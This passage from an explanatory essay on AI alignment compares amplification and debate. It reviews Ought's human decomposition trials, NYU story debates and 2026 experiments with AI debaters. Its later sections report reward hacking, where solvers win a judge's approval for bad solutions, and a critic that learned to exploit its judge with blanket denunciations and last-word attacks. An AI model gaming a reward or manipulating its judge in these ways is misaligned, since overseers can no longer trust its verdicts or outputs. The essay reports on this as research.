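Stability does give a simple bound for amplification, though. If each subanswer is wrong with probability at most ε and the person combines the subanswers correctly, then by the definition of stability the combined answer is wrong with probability at most ρε. If ρ is 4, an error rate of 0.1% at the leaves can grow to at most 6.4% over three levels. If the model also makes new errors at a rate of 0.1% each time it learns a level, the bound rises to 8.5%. If ρ is 50, the three-level bound is above 100%, so it provides no guarantee.

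So amplification benefits from the same kind of tree as debate. The bound does not show how the person would choose such a tree, and ordinary amplification, unlike prover-estimator debate, does not reward anyone for finding one.

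## What experiments show about human and AI decompositions

Experimenters have mostly tested the assumptions behind amplification and debate one at a time. Early on, they tested whether a model can learn from a good decomposition, and whether people can find one or check one that an expert built. The 2026 experiments mostly use AI debaters who argue about a single answer, without a tree of subquestions.

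### Decompositions that researchers supplied

Christiano and colleagues tested amplification in 2018 on five small algorithmic tasks. In one, the model received a rule for shuffling the numbers from 1 to 64 and had to compute where a number ends up after up to 64 shuffles. In another, it had to compute the distance between two points in a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links. A program written by the researchers chose the subquestions and combined the answers in place of a person.

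The model learned these tasks almost as quickly as a model trained on the correct answers, although each question took about twice as much computation. Ordinary training needed tens of millions of correct answers, whereas amplification needed only tens of thousands of examples of how to decompose a question. A model can therefore build on its own earlier answers without its errors growing uncontrollably, at least when the rules are exact. But the researchers already knew a good decomposition for every task, so the experiment did not test whether a person could find one.

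OpenAI's *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) used natural language but also fixed the decomposition in advance. If a text is short enough, the model summarises it directly. Otherwise, the procedure cuts it into chunks and the model summarises them in order, with the summaries of earlier chunks as context. The model then summarises the summaries.

This works for a book of any length, and nobody has to understand the plot to decide where to cut. But context only moves forwards, so if a minor detail in chapter 2 explains the ending, the model has to summarise chapter 2 without knowing that. If it omits the detail, no later step can recover it. Someone who knew the ending would ask about the detail, but a fixed split by length doesn't allow for such questions.

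### People who each see one small piece

The research organisation Ought tried to find out whether people could decompose questions themselves. In a 2018 talk, Ought described a system in which each person works on one question for perhaps 15 minutes, sees nothing else, and can pass subquestions to other people. Ought said that exercises from the middle of a maths textbook would be especially hard, because a reader normally builds up the necessary concepts by solving the easier exercises first. Ought also considered how people might interpret sentences in a language that none of them knows, and concluded that finding the right decomposition would be "substantially harder than solving the object-level task".

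The first trials used easier material, mostly reading questions from the SAT, an American university entrance test. Ought (2018) reported that 7 to 10 people met online for seven one-hour sessions, and in most sessions each person had 90 seconds for each piece of work. A question that takes one person 5 to 10 minutes took the group at least one or two hours, so they finished only a few. Ought thought the participants could learn to solve such questions reliably with more time and practice, and described the general approach as "neither surprisingly easy nor surprisingly hard".

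In a second set of trials, described in Goldhaber and Evans's *Solving math problems by relay*, people worked in a relay instead of a tree. The 103 programmers took turns on mathematical puzzles that would take one of them 20 to 90 minutes alone. Each player had ten minutes, then handed their code and notes to someone who had never seen the problem. They started 40 problems, spent 48 hours on them and solved four.

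One chain reached 41 players and still failed, partly because of a mistake in a single line of code that no player found in a ten-minute turn. One player recalled sometimes spending the whole turn reading a ten-page document. Progress was easier when an earlier player had left a self-contained job, such as writing a fast test for prime numbers.

These results are weak evidence against human decomposition. Some players could not have solved the puzzles alone, most had little practice, and there was no proper comparison with people working by themselves. Goldhaber and Evans concluded only that a relay of inexperienced players is probably less efficient than one person.

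### From full trees to a single branch

Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) gives two reasons why the organisation switched from asking people to produce answers through decomposition to asking them to evaluate answers. Any interesting task required an extremely large decomposition tree, and checking a proposed answer is often easier than producing one.

In the new trials, a judge had to decide what a critic thought of a music album but could read at most 650 characters. Two experts had read the whole review. One gave an honest answer and the other tried to convince the judge of a wrong one. The judge could ask up to six questions, and for each one a different judge chose between the experts' answers in the same way.

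The trees were still too large. Work on one lasted more than two months, with 42 subquestions and 22 participants, and never produced an answer to the top-level question. Ought then changed the rules so that the experts agreed to explore only one branch and concede the rest. Ought had started with a method much like amplification, and for practical reasons it ended up following a single path, as debate does.

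But the judges still had to think of the questions, and they did this badly. Ought had expected good strategies to emerge as people tried to win, but many of the strategies that participants tried worked only for music reviews and the game's particular rules. Ought decided that a few people, preferably with a background in probability and logic, would have to work on strategies full-time. That is a problem for ordinary amplification. Two of the suggested remedies relied on the experts instead of the judges to plan the questioning, either by asking the experts which procedure to follow or by having them write out a complete argument in advance.

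Ought also trained GPT-2, a small language model from 2019, to imitate how people decompose questions such as how much all the world's beards weigh. Its steps matched the human ones 15% of the time. This figure measures imitation, so a better decomposition than the person's would have lowered the score.

### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth, an AI alignment researcher, thought that anyone who had worked at a company of more than a dozen people could have predicted the relay results. He called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and argued that companies have every incentive to divide mental work well but do it badly. In his experience, a product designer who can also program does much better than a designer and an engineer who have to explain things to each other. He described his argument as a deliberately one-sided rant.

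A commenter who had worked on engineering teams suggested a reason. Sometimes the best way to fix a problem with a laser is to change the software, or to drop a feature the customer never needed. Someone who sees only the question about the laser can't propose either. In the commenter's experience, ten people can design something complicated together, but only because they constantly explain things to each other and end up with much the same understanding of the whole project.

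Wei Dai, another researcher, replied that economists attribute many organisational failures to people having different interests, whereas the copies in HCH would all want the same thing. Wentworth answered that he had worked at startups where about 20 people mostly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. He also worried that HCH might select for messages that people feel compelled to pass on. If someone deep in the tree ignores their question and writes that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, others could pass that message up whether or not it is true.

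Rohin Shah was optimistic for a different reason: designers could work out an elaborate way of cooperating once and use it in every copy of a model, while a company has to train each employee. Wentworth accepted this point but said that, if the case for HCH depends on it, testing it with people should be a high priority.

Shah had also predicted the relay's difficulties before anyone played. He guessed that one hard puzzle would take the relay at least 50 times as long as it would take him alone, or about 1,500 players at ten minutes each. He recalled that Ought had deliberately chosen hard cases, so he did not take its failures as a reason to give up on decomposition.

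Wentworth's examples are strongest as evidence against the assumption that a person can work out how to divide a problem before solving it. They are weaker evidence against debate, because an engineer who has already found the fix for the laser may be able to explain it in steps. Debate still needs a judge who can follow each step without knowing the whole project, and Ought directly tested whether judges can do this.

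### Checking an argument one step at a time

In *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020), experts chose the decomposition. An expert read a film review by Roger Ebert and wrote a claim about it that was almost certainly true or almost certainly false. The expert then supported the claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations. A second expert added quotations that counted against the argument. Each judge saw only one step and estimated how likely it was to hold.

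At least four people judged each step, and Ought accepted a claim only if every step in its argument passed. The analysis covered 49 claims, 24 of them true, and 2,722 judgements:

| What the judges saw | Accepted claims that were true | True claims that were accepted | Overall accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim and quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| Subclaims and quotations, one step at a time | 91% | 42% | 69% |

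Rejecting every claim would have been right 51% of the time, so the argument trees helped somewhat. But Ought chose the pass marks separately for each row after seeing the results. With two other reasonable settings, accuracy for the full trees fell to 59% and 55%. The experiment also couldn't show whether adding subclaims was better than using quotations alone.

Requiring every step to pass makes it hard for true claims to pass. Judges disagreed widely about the same step, and the full trees had about four steps each. If judges accepted each sound step 80% of the time, independently of the others, a sound four-step argument would pass only 41% of the time.

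False claims sometimes passed because the pieces lacked context. One claim was that a film featured high-school activists, supported by quotations in which the reviewer called them "kids" and "brats". The full review made it clear that they were adults, but the evidence was scattered and the second expert could quote only short passages. In another case, a reviewer was glad that a banned film's artistic treatment of history had spread in China, but four subclaims made it seem that the reviewer was glad its political message had spread. The second expert could not point this out because no single quotation showed the difference.

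Ought proposed letting the second expert write explanations, which would bring the procedure closer to debate. Although the trees here had at most two levels and came from reviews that a person can read in minutes, judges often didn't notice that a key piece of evidence was missing, so having an expert find the decomposition didn't make its steps easy to check.

### Debates about stories

Researchers at New York University (NYU) let their judges read whole debates. Julian Michael, one of the researchers, described the experiments in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate*. They hired half of the university's debating team to argue about short stories of 5,000 to 8,000 words. The judges couldn't read the story, but they could see quotations that the experimenters guaranteed were genuine. In a comparison condition called consultancy, the judge heard from only one person, who had a 50% chance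 of having to defend the wrong answer.

Judges did significantly better with debate, and their confidence better predicted whether they were right. In later experiments with AI debaters on similar tasks, judges became more accurate as the debaters became more skilled. Debate did not help in DeepMind experiments on questions without a text to quote from, including advanced science questions.

Whether the judge lacks access or skill matters for decomposition. In a dispute about a story, an honest debater can often settle it by quoting one passage. The judge can't see the story but has the skills to understand it, and could read all of it in about half an hour. On a hard science question, the debater may need to supply a chain of reasoning that the judge can't follow, and there may be no passage that settles the question.

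The NYU result therefore supports the claim that a critic can help a person notice what one advocate leaves out. It provides little evidence about whether a large tree exists or whether debaters can find it. In the 2020 physics debates, by contrast, the honest side struggled with arguments that had dozens of steps and a flaw nobody could locate.

### AI debaters in 2026

According to Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization*, most published experiments use debate to help a judge reach a verdict, not to train the debaters. This matters because training gives debaters many chances to learn what fools the judge.

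In *When does debate help a weak judge?*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) tested debate for evaluation. One copy of a strong model answered a problem in code, logic or maths, another copy could criticise the answer, and a weaker model judged whether it was correct. According to an earlier version of the paper, they chose such problems because a program could check the answers. Debate beat consultancy only when the judge was capable enough, for example when Claude Opus 4.5 judged Opus 4.6 and when Gemini 3 Flash judged Gemini 3.1 Pro.

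*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) used debate in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), in which one model's verdicts serve as another model's reward. Alice solves a maths problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a judge that doesn't change during training decides whether Alice is right. Without Bob, Alice learned to win approval for bad solutions. Adding Bob made this less common, and peak accuracy recovered 45% of the performance gap the researchers were trying to close.

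When the researchers weakened the judge further, they could make up for it with an extra round of debate. But they also had to limit the debaters to 150 words, and thought the debaters would probably learn to exploit the judge without some such limit.

Researchers at MATS, a training programme for AI safety, saw this happen in a similar game in 2026. They trained copies of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on competition maths, with an 8-billion-parameter Llama model as the judge. The solutions became more accurate during training. They ended up better than those of a model trained without a critic, but worse than those of a model rewarded for correct answers. But after about 50 training steps in the longer version of the debate, the judge began to reject correct solutions much more often.

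The critic had learned to denounce every solution in strong language. In longer debates, it would first agree that a solution looked right and then attack it in the last turn, when the solver could no longer reply. The researchers blamed rules that rewarded the critic only for rejections and always gave it the last word. They thought the solver kept improving because better solutions were still more likely to be accepted. The researchers ran each version only once and called the results "signs-of-life".

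They also mentioned forthcoming work by others in which a critic that never trains may do better than one that does. If that result holds up, the benefit comes from having any critic, and the original argument for training opponents against each other would be much weaker.

Judge hacking is relevant to the comparison with amplification because a model that only imitates gains nothing by misleading the person, whereas debate requires a judge who can withstand opponents trained to exploit every weakness. In these experiments, the judge failed even on a single written solution, where there was no tree in which to hide a flaw.

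### Letting a model build the tree

Guan and Hou came closest to testing decompositions chosen by models. They trained Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters on prover-estimator debate. The debates were about questions on long passages of text, and a stronger model judged the last subclaim.

The prover often failed to produce a usable tree. In a sample debate from the 3-billion-parameter model, the first subclaim misrepresented the original claim, and the next one had little to do with the first. The estimator gave probabilities close to 50% at every level, even though it could read the passage. With the smallest model, the estimator's accuracy stayed around 60% for most of training.

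Guan and Hou blamed a mismatch between incentives and learning, but their measurements support a narrower conclusion. The prover's behaviour barely differed from the original model's, so training taught it very little, good or bad. They also trained the estimator directly on the stronger model's verdicts, whereas in the original protocol the estimator's reward is the opposite of the prover's.

In the experiment, small models with little training did not learn to decompose questions. The trees were shallow and the researchers did not test for obfuscated arguments, so the experiment doesn't show whether the protocol would stop a capable model from hiding a flaw. The 2026 experiments used stronger models but did not ask them for a tree, so they left the question open.

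### The comparison that is missing

None of these experiments tests amplification and debate on the same questions. None compares the final answers of a group given subquestions chosen by people with those of a group given subquestions chosen by models. The evidence that debate needs less from people therefore has to come from separate trials with different tasks, time limits and participants.

Most of the debate experiments would not reveal a bad decomposition, because the judge reads the entire exchange of an answer and one or two rounds of criticism. Nobody has to accept a large claim just because the opponent chose to dispute a different one. A model can therefore do well without knowing how to split a question, and a debater has little room to spread a small chance of error over a thousand subclaims.

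Jacob Pfau suggested questions that would be harder to settle this way, such as "Does this textbook use theorem Y to prove theorem X?" Only the debaters can see the textbook's proof. A dishonest debater could present a different proof that is correct at every step, so the honest debater couldn't point to a mathematical error and would have to argue about which proof is more natural for that book. Pfau wanted to find out how often stable arguments support such judgements.

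Experimenters could compare the two methods by giving the same model and the same amount of computation to a person who chooses the subquestions and to two debaters who choose their own. The questions would need known answers and arguments too long for the judge to read in full. Some would also need a tempting but useless decomposition, such as searching for the factors of a large number. The experimenters would have to decide whether the person may ask the model for subquestions. Allowing this would be closer to how anyone would use amplification today, but the trial would then test how well people can use a model's advice about decomposition rather than whether they can find the decomposition themselves.
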